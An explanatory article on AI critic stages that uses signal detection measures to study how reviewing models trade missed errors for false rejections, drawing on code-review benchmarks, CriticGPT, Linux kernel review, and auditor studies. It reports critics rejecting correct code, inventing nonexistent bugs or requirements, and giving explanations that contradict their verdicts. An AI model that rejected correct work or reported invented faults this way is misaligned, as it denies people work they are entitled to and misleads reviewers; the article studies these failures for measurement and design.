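# Do critic stages in AI systems reduce errors, or trade them for overcaution?

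## How a critic stage works and the two errors it can make

A critic stage is a step in an AI system in which a model judges a piece of work before the system accepts, revises or blocks it. The work may be an answer, a computer program, a user's request, or a command that an AI agent is about to run. The critic may be a second model or the same model with different instructions. Developers add critic stages because language models produce work much faster than people can check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs in which one model now checks another.

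A critic reduces errors when it stops bad work. But it can also reject good work, and its criticism can lead the author model to make a correct answer wrong. Counting the faults a critic finds misses both harms. Researchers measure these harms with a handful of quantities, most of which come from research on human perception and from medical testing.

### The parts of a critic stage

Suppose an online shop uses a language model, the author model, to draft replies to customers' emails. A second model, the critic, reads the customer's email, the shop's rules and the draft, then accepts or rejects the draft. If a customer asks whether she can return a pair of shoes after 25 days, and the shop allows 30, a draft that tells her yes is good and one that tells her no is flawed.

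If the shop runs the critic as a gate, the verdict alone decides whether the draft goes to the customer. When the critic rejects a draft, a member of staff writes the reply instead. If the shop runs the critic as a revision loop, the critic sends the author model its verdict and a written criticism, and the author model may revise the draft before it goes out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in commercial use. Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it asks permission first. In auto mode, a model makes most of these approval decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that go beyond what the user authorised. Low-risk steps such as reading a file skip the check. A blocked command does not run, but the agent is given a reason and can look for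 a safer route, so the gate also works partly as a loop.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a revision loop in its simplest form, in which one model solved olympiad mathematics problems and another reviewed the solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the solution but never the correct answer. It either accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, the first model received its own solution and the critique and wrote one revision, which became the final answer even if it was no better. An empty or unreadable review counted as an acceptance, so a critic that broke down would let every solution through.

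Tanveer separately counted four ways a rejection in a loop can end. A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and damage does the reverse. A miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another, as when the shop's model first tells the customer that the limit is 14 days and then, after criticism, that it is 21. In the fourth case, the author model returns the same answer. The author model's uptake is how often it changes its work in response to criticism.

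### Two errors with confusing names

A critic makes a false acceptance if it lets the wrong reply about the shoes go out, and a false rejection if it holds back the right one. Researchers usually use the term over-refusal for one form of false rejection, turning down a harmless request to a chatbot.

A critic's catch rate is the share of flawed items it rejects, so a catch rate of 90% means it wrongly accepts 10% of them. Its false-rejection rate is the share of good items it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when good items far outnumber flawed ones.

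Many papers instead use "false positive" and "false negative", but they assign the terms in opposite ways. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models pairs of correct and buggy programs and asked whether each met its requirement. Their false positive is a buggy program that the model accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the term the same way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during training. At Anthropic, by contrast, a false positive is a harmless command that the gate blocks.

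The difference comes from what counts as the positive result. A critic that looks for faults is positive when it rejects, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease, but a checker that awards marks is positive when it accepts. "False alarm" has the same problem. Chen and colleagues use it for correct work that is rejected. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, uses it for a wrong answer that is accepted. Applying one paper's definition of a false positive to another paper's rate can reverse the finding. "False acceptance" and "false rejection", which Jin and Chen also use, avoid this risk because each term names the error.

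### Sensitivity, criterion and informedness

Signal detection theory applies when an observer must answer yes or no based on uncertain evidence. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that the theory began in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, and that it splits performance into two parts.

Picture every draft reply as giving the critic some amount of evidence of a fault. Flawed drafts give more on average, but the two groups overlap: some good drafts look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The critic rejects whatever lies above a certain line. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-rejection rate, the standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and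 colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out for language models, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. When rejection counts as the positive result, a critic with a negative c rejects on little evidence, and one with a positive c rejects only on strong evidence. Cai and colleagues instead count acceptance as the positive result, which leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so a lower c means the critic accepts more readily.

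Informedness, written J, is the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate. It is 0 for a critic that does no better than chance and 1 for a critic that catches every error without rejecting anything correct. Medical researchers call it Youden's index. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, argues for informedness over more common measures such as accuracy and recall, because a system with lower informedness can score higher on any of them.

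Now let the shop try four critics on 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are flawed.

| Critic | Catch rate (H) | False-rejection rate (F) | d′ | c | J | Flawed drafts caught | Good drafts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 0.70 | 80 | 90 |
| Moderate | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 0.70 | 90 | 180 |
| Strict | 97% | 40% | 2.13 | −0.81 | 0.57 | 97 | 360 |
| Sharper | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 90 | 90 |

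The moderate critic catches ten more flawed drafts than the lenient one, but it also rejects ninety more good ones. Its d′ is the same, so it is no better at telling flawed drafts from good ones. The strict critic rejects still more of both. Only the sharper critic is better at telling them apart, catching as many flawed drafts as the moderate critic while rejecting half as many good ones. A team that looked only at the catch rate would see steady progress from lenient to moderate to strict, and could not tell the moderate critic from the sharper one.

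A critic that rejects nine drafts in ten at random also has a catch rate of 90%, with d′ and J both at zero. Tanveer makes the same point about reviewers, who can reach a high catch rate by rejecting indiscriminately. A fall in false rejections can mislead too, because the critic may have become better at the task or merely more reluctant to flag anything. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) therefore treat measuring the catch rate alongside the false-rejection rate as the minimum for interpreting any change (*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*).

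A single accuracy score can hide which of the two errors a model tends to make. Dong and colleagues report results for two models on a test of whether an AI agent should call a tool, such as a search engine. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, which average their success rates on cases that need the tool and cases that do not. One model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Despite their similar scores, the first model needs to call the tool more often and the second less often.

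Splitting a critic's performance into d′ and c relies on assumptions that do not always hold. In theory, rewards and penalties shift c without changing d′. Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is, would also shift only c when models answer factual questions, and found that it changed both c and the measured d′. The formulas above also assume that flawed and good items have the same spread of evidence, but Cacioli found unequal spreads between right and wrong answers in all 42 conditions. A d′ computed from one catch rate and one false-rejection rate is therefore an approximation, precise enough to distinguish 2.1 from 0.5 but too rough for a difference between 2.1 and 2.2 to mean much.

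J is calculated from the two rates alone, without assuming bell curves. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it for choosing among models that judge other models' output, on the grounds that it does not change with the share of flawed items or the choice of positive class. One of their examples has 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because its J is higher, 0.61 to 0.49.

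A catches 16 more violations than B but wrongly flags 64 more responses, so A is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a wrong flag. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, written about medical tests, objects that J has an unstated ratio of its own built in, which depends on the share of positive cases. If 10% of items are flawed, picking the critic with the highest J amounts to treating a missed flaw as nine times as bad as a false rejection. That may be right for some teams, but the note recommends stating the weight given to each error openly instead of using J by default.

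### What a gate costs

The expected cost of a gate's errors is a sum of two products:

cost = (flawed items missed × cost of a miss) + (good items rejected × cost of a false rejection)

Chen and colleagues use the same sum for AI auditors, and they treat the balance between the two errors as a decision about costs.

In the shop, with the moderate critic as the gate, 100 of the 1,000 drafts are flawed. The gate catches 90 of them and misses 10. Of the 900 good drafts it rejects 20%, which is 180. Without the gate, all 100 flawed replies would reach customers. The gate therefore saves 90 misses and adds 180 false rejections, and it pays only if a missed error costs more than twice as much as a false rejection. In general, if b is the base rate, the share of items that are flawed before the critic sees them, a gate pays when

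cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false rejection > (1 − b)F ÷ bH

The right-hand side grows as flaws become rarer, so the same critic can pay for itself in one setting and lose money in another.

The shop could also use the lenient critic, which is better than no critic once a miss does about 1.1 times as much harm as a false rejection. Moving from the lenient critic to the moderate one catches ten more wrong replies but rejects ninety more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false rejection. Moving from moderate to strict catches seven more wrong replies but rejects 180 more good ones, which raises that threshold to about 26 times. If sending a wrong reply does five times as much harm as holding back a good one, the moderate critic is better than no critic, but the lenient critic is better than both.

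High ratios do occur. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the household smoke alarm to explain why bodily defences such as pain, cough and anxiety so often go off needlessly. When a response does little harm and a missed danger may be catastrophic, the best setting produces many false alarms. Nesse adds that better information, which separates danger from noise more clearly, allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, as the sharper critic does in the shop example.

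The cost formula also omits the cost of running the critic and the cost of correct rejections. In the shop, staff have to write a new reply for each of the 270 rejected drafts, although only 90 needed one. If that labour is the whole cost of a rejection, the moderate gate breaks even when a miss costs three times as much as a rewrite, not twice.

### What a revision loop changes

A rejected draft in a loop goes back to the author model, so the critic's two error rates no longer decide the outcome by themselves. What counts is how many wrong answers end up right and how many right answers end up wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, who studied critics that interrupt AI agents in the middle of a task and who speak of recovery and disruption, give the arithmetic. Let p be the share of items that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that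 the loop repairs, and d the share of successes that it damages. (This d is a rate of damage and has nothing to do with the sensitivity d′.) Then:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The first term is what the loop gains and the second is what it loses. The loop helps when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Moving the part of the right-hand side that contains p over to the left gives p(r + d) > d, and dividing by r + d gives the break-even condition:

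p > d / (r + d)

The shop's author model fails on 10% of drafts, so p is 0.10. Suppose the loop repairs half of the failures and damages 5% of the successes. Out of 1,000 drafts, it fixes 50 and spoils 45, a net gain of five. If it damages 10% of the successes instead, it spoils 90, and the shop sends out 40 more wrong replies than it would without a critic. The break-even failure rate in that case is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%, and the loop adds errors because the author model's failure rate is below that. On a set of difficult complaints where half of the drafts fail, the same loop fixes 250 per thousand and spoils 50.

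The critic's error rates still matter, because they limit r and d. In a loop that revises only after a rejection, r is the catch rate multiplied by the share of caught flaws that revision fixes, and d is the false-rejection rate multiplied by the share of wrongly rejected answers that revision breaks. If revision fixes 60% of the flawed drafts that the moderate critic catches, the loop repairs 54 drafts. The critic also rejects 180 good drafts, so the loop adds more errors than it removes if revision breaks more than 54 of them, or 30%. An author model that ignores most criticism would stay under that limit even with a poor critic, so a low damage rate alone is weak evidence of the critic's judgement.

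The measured values of r and d depend on how the comparison was run. Vasudev and colleagues compare the agent alone with the agent plus critic on the same tasks. When a model solves each task again in each arm, some tasks flip between success and failure by chance, and those flips count as recoveries and disruptions. They cancel out on average in the net change, but they inflate both r and d. Tanveer removed this noise by having the author model solve each problem once and giving every reviewer that solution.

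## Code reviewers asked to explain and repair

Many developers want a code reviewer to explain why a program is wrong and preferably to correct it. Asking a model for an explanation and a fix might also make it read the code more carefully. Jin and Chen tested whether this request helps. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it more than doubled the total number of errors.

### Three prompts and five models

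Jin and Chen drew their pairs of correct and buggy programs from over 700 small Python tasks in three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. With the shortest prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With a longer one, they also had to explain the verdict briefly. With the full prompt, they had to give a verdict and then, if it was no, provide an explanation and corrected code.

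Each cell below gives the false-rejection rate followed by the false-acceptance rate, in per cent.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0 | 87.9 / about 0 |
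| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

When GPT-4o gave only a verdict on HumanEval programs, it rejected 43 correct ones and accepted 4 buggy ones, for 47 errors in all. With the full prompt, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones. On MBPP, the full prompt increased false rejections from 184 to 451 and reduced false acceptances from 19 to almost none, which raised the error rate from 20% to 44%. Half of the programs are buggy, so rejecting every program would give an error rate of 50%.

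Informedness on MBPP fell from 0.60 to 0.12, mostly because GPT-4o became more willing to flag code as faulty. On HumanEval, its criterion c moved from about −0.7 to −1.7, while d′, its ability to tell faulty code from correct code, fell from 2.6 to roughly 2.1. (A catch rate of 100% makes d′ infinite, so this estimate counts half a miss.) Mazaheri and Mazaheri report the opposite shift, towards leniency, in AI auditors.

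A team that cares only about keeping bugs out might still accept this trade-off. On MBPP, the full prompt prevented 19 false acceptances but caused 267 more false rejections, so it is worth using if accepting a buggy program does more than 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That threshold assumes that half of all programs are buggy. If one in ten is, it rises to about 126 times.

The other models changed less, and not always in the same direction. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 16 more correct programs with the full prompt and accepted three fewer buggy ones. For Mistral, asking for an explanation lowered false rejection on all three benchmarks, but more than doubled false acceptances on HumanEval. On MBPP, its false rejection fell by 13 points and its false acceptance rose by only two, so the total fell. Gemini made slightly fewer errors of both kinds on HumanEval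 when it was also asked for an explanation.

Asking for a fix as well as an explanation had a more consistent effect than asking for an explanation alone. It raised the false rejection rate on every benchmark for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting about nine in ten correct programs. Mistral had become more lenient when asked only to explain, but it rejected 74.3% of correct MBPP programs when it also had to supply a fix.

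Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the full prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment. In that set, Gemini's false-rejection rate on HumanEval is 25.0% instead of 34.1%, which would eliminate its increase over the verdict-only prompt, and Claude's is 46.0% instead of 36.0%. GPT-4o's rate differs by less than three points between the two sets, far too little to explain its jump from 26.2%.

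### Why a request for a fix may presuppose a fault

Jin and Chen argue that a model asked to justify and repair code starts to assume that the code has a defect. The wording of the full prompt makes this plausible, because most of it is about two further instructions that apply only if the model answers no. The prompt that asks for an explanation but no fix requests reasons for either verdict, and its effect varied from model to model. Uneven wording cannot be the whole cause, though, because this more balanced prompt by itself raised GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on HumanEval by 32 points.

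The order of the steps also matters. Both longer prompts ask for the verdict first, and a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a model that follows the instructions gives its yes-or-no verdict before explaining it. The explanation therefore cannot improve the verdict, but the request for an explanation can still affect it because the model reads that request before answering.

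Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model explanations for rejecting correct code by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) cited a nonexistent logic error, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on an invented requirement, such as a constraint that the task never mentions. False reports of boundary errors made up 13.2%, for example that a comparison should include the end value when the code was already right. Misreadings of the specification accounted for 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare, so a developer would mostly have to investigate failures that did not exist.

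Jin and Chen suggest that models treat the frequency of boundary mistakes in real code as proof that the program under review contains one. They recommend that a reviewer cite the exact clause of the requirement that the code violates and give an input that demonstrates the failure.

The explanations were also a poor guide to whether the verdicts were sound. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for explanations that contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o's own reviews had 61, and in 93% of them it rejected a program while describing it as correct. Gemini's had 147, and in most of them it accepted a program and then listed faults. Even when models rightly rejected a buggy program, they often named the wrong kind of bug. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's explanation matched the true bug type in 59.1% of such cases, although it described the symptom correctly in 98.2%. In one program, a loop that counted digits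 stopped at the wrong value, but the reviewer reported that some logic was missing. In a revision loop, the model that wrote the program would have received that diagnosis to guide its repair.

### Running the fix, or changing the prompt

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the model's proposed fix to check its verdict. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to acceptance. It does the same if only the original passes. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests, and the model is shown the failed tests and may judge again, up to twice.

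Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance usually rose by one to three points. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's rates after filtering were 23.2% false rejection and 1.8% false acceptance, close to the 26.2% and 2.4% it had reached when it gave only a verdict. For GPT-4o, then, the filter mainly reversed the added errors from the longer prompt. Claude improved more, with its false-rejection rate on HumanEval falling to 8.7%, a third of its verdict-only rate, and false acceptance at 3.1%.

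These gains depend on having good tests. The benchmark's tests define what counts as a correct program, so the filter checks programs against something close to the answer key. A team with tests that good could run them on the original code and learn most of what it needs without a critic. If the tests miss cases, a buggy program can pass them and get through the filter. Jin and Chen think this is probably why false acceptance rose by 2.5 points for several models on QuixBugs.

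An easier remedy is to change the prompt. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier study that used only correct programs, tested two alternative prompts. The two-phase prompt has the model list what the requirement obliges the code to do, check each obligation, and only then give a verdict. The behavioural comparison prompt has the model describe what the code should do and what it does, then compare the two.

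With the two-phase prompt, the share of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o accepted rose from 52.4% to 72.0%, a gain of 19.6 percentage points, although the paper gives the gain as 61. On MBPP, the same prompt lowered the share from 63.7% to 48.3%. GPT-4o did better with behavioural comparison, scoring 85.4% on HumanEval, 68.9% on MBPP and 90.0% on QuixBugs, but this method lowered Gemini's score on MBPP.

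Jin and Chen attribute the improvement partly to removing the request for a fix, but the baseline was the verdict-only prompt, which never included that request. A more likely cause is that both new prompts put the analysis before the verdict, where it can influence the answer. The 2025 study also included no buggy programs, so the new prompts may only have made GPT-4o more lenient.

### Limits of the benchmark evidence

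Newer models have replaced all five that Jin and Chen tested in 2026, so the rates in the table describe old versions. The rates also depend on details of the set-up. GPT-4o with a verdict-only prompt rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 one. Jin and Chen used one wording for each type of prompt, and they acknowledge that a paraphrase could change the results.

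The programs are short, self-contained functions. A reviewer of real software must handle dependencies, stored state and code spread over many files, and check security and speed as well as correct output. This could lead reviewers to accept more faulty code or reject more correct code.

Some of the false rejections may not be model errors. A brief requirement can allow several behaviours, and the reference solution implements only one of them. A model that reasonably interprets the requirement another way then counts as wrong for rejecting the reference. This could account for part of the high rates on MBPP, where Claude rejected 58.5% of correct programs even when it gave only a verdict. Ambiguity does not explain why GPT-4o's rate more than doubled on the same programs when only the prompt changed.

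### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI had met a similar trade-off two years earlier, while training a model to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, CriticGPT, which was built to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers during training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and recorded them. They then rated whether each critique caught the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Further training rewarded the model for critiques that contractors preferred.

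CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. But the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a nonexistent one. Models that reported nonexistent bugs more often also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of a quality score from a separate model and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which missed fewer problems but included more invented ones. The researchers did not know which bonus size would train the best model, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole training process.

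Adding a person improved on that curve. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or edit its comments, produced critiques about as comprehensive as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. These teams resembled the sharper critic in the shop example, rather than a stricter or more lenient one. Contractors working alone still invented the fewest bugs. The main evaluations used only code with known bugs, so they did not measure how often CriticGPT would fault a correct program.

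### AI review of real patches

AI agents now review a large amount of real software, where there is no list of known faults to check their comments against. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI agents on 342 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Of the 53,086 comments they could classify, they counted 37,512 (71%) as useful, meaning that a person marked the comment's thread as resolved or wrote that the problem was fixed. Since a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything, 71% probably overstates the share of comments that identified a real fault.

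Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved, most often because the suggestion was incorrect or the design choice was deliberate. The best predictor that developers would resolve a comment was that it included a code suggestion. Suggested fixes are thus popular with developers, even though asking for them made most of Jin and Chen's models reject more correct code.

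The most public argument about noise concerns the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers send proposed changes, or patches, to mailing lists for review. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced a system that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main list. In his test, it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. He had no comparable figure for false alarms. After reading samples, he judged that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many trivial points, and he asked for a vetted set of faultless patches to measure these problems properly.

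Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, wanted to make Sashiko's review mandatory for memory-management patches. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, objected that the figure was the share of reviews that identified at least one real bug. A review with one correct comment and four false ones counts as a hit, so the share of correct comments must be lower.

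The post's analysis covers 466 findings but does not assess whether they were correct. About 9% concerned older bugs in the surrounding code, and these were concentrated in 19% of the reviews. Such a finding can be valuable, but it can also be a poor reason to delay the patch, even if true, because the patch's author did not cause the bug. Stoakes's reply to a June 2026 thread quotes the developer Kiryl Shutsemau, who sent fixes for six older bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing his other work.

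Developers disagree about how much the false alarms matter. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, reported that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable. He added that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but developers call them questions. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, another LWN comment, suggested that a convincing false alarm may lead a developer to change correct code and introduce a bug, whereas people usually assume it only wastes time. A reviewer that catches half of all bugs could therefore still make the software worse. Another reader replied that, in his experience, only Sashiko's tentative claims had been wrong, never its firm ones. None of these figures measures how often false alarms lead to new bugs.

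The available error counts come from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*. They cite an evaluation in which 16 of 48 Sashiko review threads were incorrect. In their own samples from a month of Sashiko's emails, 21.2% received a reply and developers confirmed a bug in 9.3%. Unanswered reports aren't necessarily false, since kernel developers also ignored about four in five emails from Syzbot, an automated tester that reports crashes it has observed. However, developers confirmed 84% of the Syzbot reports they answered (16.4% of all its reports), compared with 44% of the Sashiko reports they answered.

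Wu and colleagues then tried to write programs that would trigger the bugs alleged in 100 Sashiko findings. They succeeded for 49 and sent those programs to the mailing lists, where maintainers confirmed 34, or 69.4%. Much of the rise from 9.3% is due to selection, because a false finding can seldom produce a matching crash. The selection is still useful, because a critic that sent only findings with a working demonstration would spare maintainers most of the false ones, though it would also hold back any real bug it could not reproduce.

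## Auditors whose threshold moves with what they read

Jin and Chen made GPT-4o stricter by changing its instructions. A critic's verdicts can also shift when the instructions and the work stay the same and only the text around them changes. Three research teams measured such shifts in 2026, and all three found that the extra text moved the critic's criterion, its threshold for rejecting work, with no clear change in its sensitivity. The critics rejected more good work in one study and became more lenient in the other two.

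### A French restaurant in Nashville

AI agents often deliver an answer together with an account of how they checked it. A confident account might lead an auditor to accept a flawed answer, or it might give a suspicious auditor more claims to doubt. To test which happens, Chen and colleagues had five models audit restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks built from real Yelp reviews.

In one task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that meets three criteria: budget, food and service. The auditor sees four candidates with their price tiers, seven review excerpts, and an assistant's recommendation. In the good version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which is in the second of four price tiers and meets all three criteria. In the flawed version, it recommends Chateau West, which is in the third tier and fails on budget. In one excerpt, a reviewer complains about an "$80 substandard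 meal for two" there.

Chen and colleagues varied only the account of how the assistant had checked its recommendation and the labels on the reviews. Some recommendations came with no account. A concise account listed four steps, ending with the choice of the best match. A detailed one went through the criteria one at a time and said each was satisfied. The fullest account added that the assistant had gone back to the budget evidence and confirmed that the restaurant met the requirement, although Chateau West did not. Each review excerpt was labeled with the restaurant's name in only half of the trials, so in the rest the auditor could not tell from the excerpt which restaurant had served the $80 meal. Each model judged every combination three times, which yielded 4,551 usable judgments.

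The auditors still caught bad recommendations when they read the accounts. Over all trials, the catch rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with either of the longer ones, and in 98% of catches the auditor named the criterion that the restaurant violated. But when the excerpts carried no names, auditors who read accounts rejected more good recommendations. The false-rejection rate rose from 39% with no account to 50% with a concise one and 60% with a detailed one, and stayed at 60% with the fullest. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The response criterion c moved from −0.94 to −1.59, further towards rejection, while sensitivity (d′) was 2.42 with no account and 2.66 with a detailed one.

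d′ is imprecise at a catch rate this high. Without an account, the auditors missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations. With a detailed account they missed none, so the second d′ is again based on half a miss. One real miss would have lowered it to about 2.3. The data show no loss of sensitivity, but they could not have revealed a small one. Informedness fell from 0.60 to 0.40 because the auditors had almost no errors left to catch and rejected another fifth of the good recommendations.

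Most of the rise came from three open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. The table gives their false-rejection rates in per cent.

| Auditor | No names, no account | No names, fullest account | With names, no account | With names, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 | 96 | 25 | 65 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53 | 75 | 26 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 58 | 5 | 30 |

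The other two auditors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without names, their rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero. The two share a developer and also differ from the other three in size and training, so the experiment cannot show what made them steadier.

Length alone does not explain the shift. Qwen rejected 98% of good recommendations when it read the detailed account and 96% when it read the fullest account, which was the longest.

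### Why the auditors rejected good recommendations

An auditor that cannot tell which restaurant served an overpriced meal has some reason to doubt all of them. With the fullest account, adding restaurant names to the excerpts cut Qwen's false rejection rate by about 32 points and Gemma's by 28. But the accounts still made all three open-weight models stricter when every excerpt was named.

Chen and colleagues used two models to sort the reasons the auditors gave for all 934 false rejections, and two people who sorted a sample of 103 mostly agreed with the models. About 60% of the rejections made without names cited the difficulty of matching reviews to restaurants, but nobody found any rejections of that kind when names were included.

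False rejections fell by less than those percentages suggest. They dropped by 250, from 592 without names to 342 with them, although auditors had cited the missing names in about 355 of the original 592. Rejections because no review positively confirmed a criterion rose from roughly 60 to roughly 170. Some auditors seem to have found a new reason to reject once the names were added, so a critic's stated reason is an imperfect guide to what would make it accept. Most of the remaining rejections cited negative evidence in the reviews. Some of those may be defensible, since a restaurant can have good service overall and still have a customer who complained about it.

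If an auditor's confidence fell when it was wrong, a team could send its low-confidence rejections to a person. Gemma's average confidence fell from 91.3 out of 100 when it rightly accepted a recommendation to 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 79.8 to 66.1. Qwen made the most false rejections, but its confidence barely changed, from 94.9 to 94.4, so this safeguard would fail for Qwen.

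### What the detailed account costs

Chen and colleagues calculated the harm from auditors' errors on 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, with no names on the reviews. With no account, the auditors miss 7 flawed recommendations and reject 195 good ones, for a total of 202 units if both errors are equally harmful. With a detailed account, they miss none and reject 300 good ones, for 300 units. The detailed account therefore prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

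If only one recommendation in ten is flawed, the threshold rises to 135 times. Both figures are uncertain because the 7 prevented misses are scaled up from the four or so that the auditors actually made. A couple more or fewer misses would change the threshold a lot, though hardly enough to make the account worthwhile for a team that weighs the two errors about equally. Such a team can remove or shorten the account before the auditor reads it, as Chen and colleagues suggest for models that prove susceptible.

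### An earlier audit that makes the next one more lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri found a shift in the other direction. They had three open-weight models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Before some of the checks, they placed a finished exchange in the conversation, in which the same model had audited a solution to a different problem and then, on request, produced a corrected version. A system that checks and repairs many items in one conversation builds up this kind of history. The request to audit the new solution was identical with or without the history. The repair was already finished, whereas in Jin and Chen's prompts the fix was part of the current task.

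Any earlier conversation, whatever its topic, might change a model's behaviour. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore built a control in which the model had restated another mathematics problem in its own words without solving it. They based each restatement's word count on the length of the audit exchange it replaced, so the two histories were about equally long. The control did not mention errors, checking or repair.

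Compared with this control, the audit history lowered the false-rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings. Compared with no history, the control raised one model's rate by only 1.6 points and changed the other two by 0.3 points or less. The leniency therefore came from the content of the earlier exchange rather than from having one.

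The criterion, c, moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 13 of them. No change in sensitivity, d′, remained significant after the correction. A small gain in sensitivity may still have gone undetected, since 13 of the 15 estimates for d′ were positive and a change in d′ had to be twice as large as a change in c to pass the same test.

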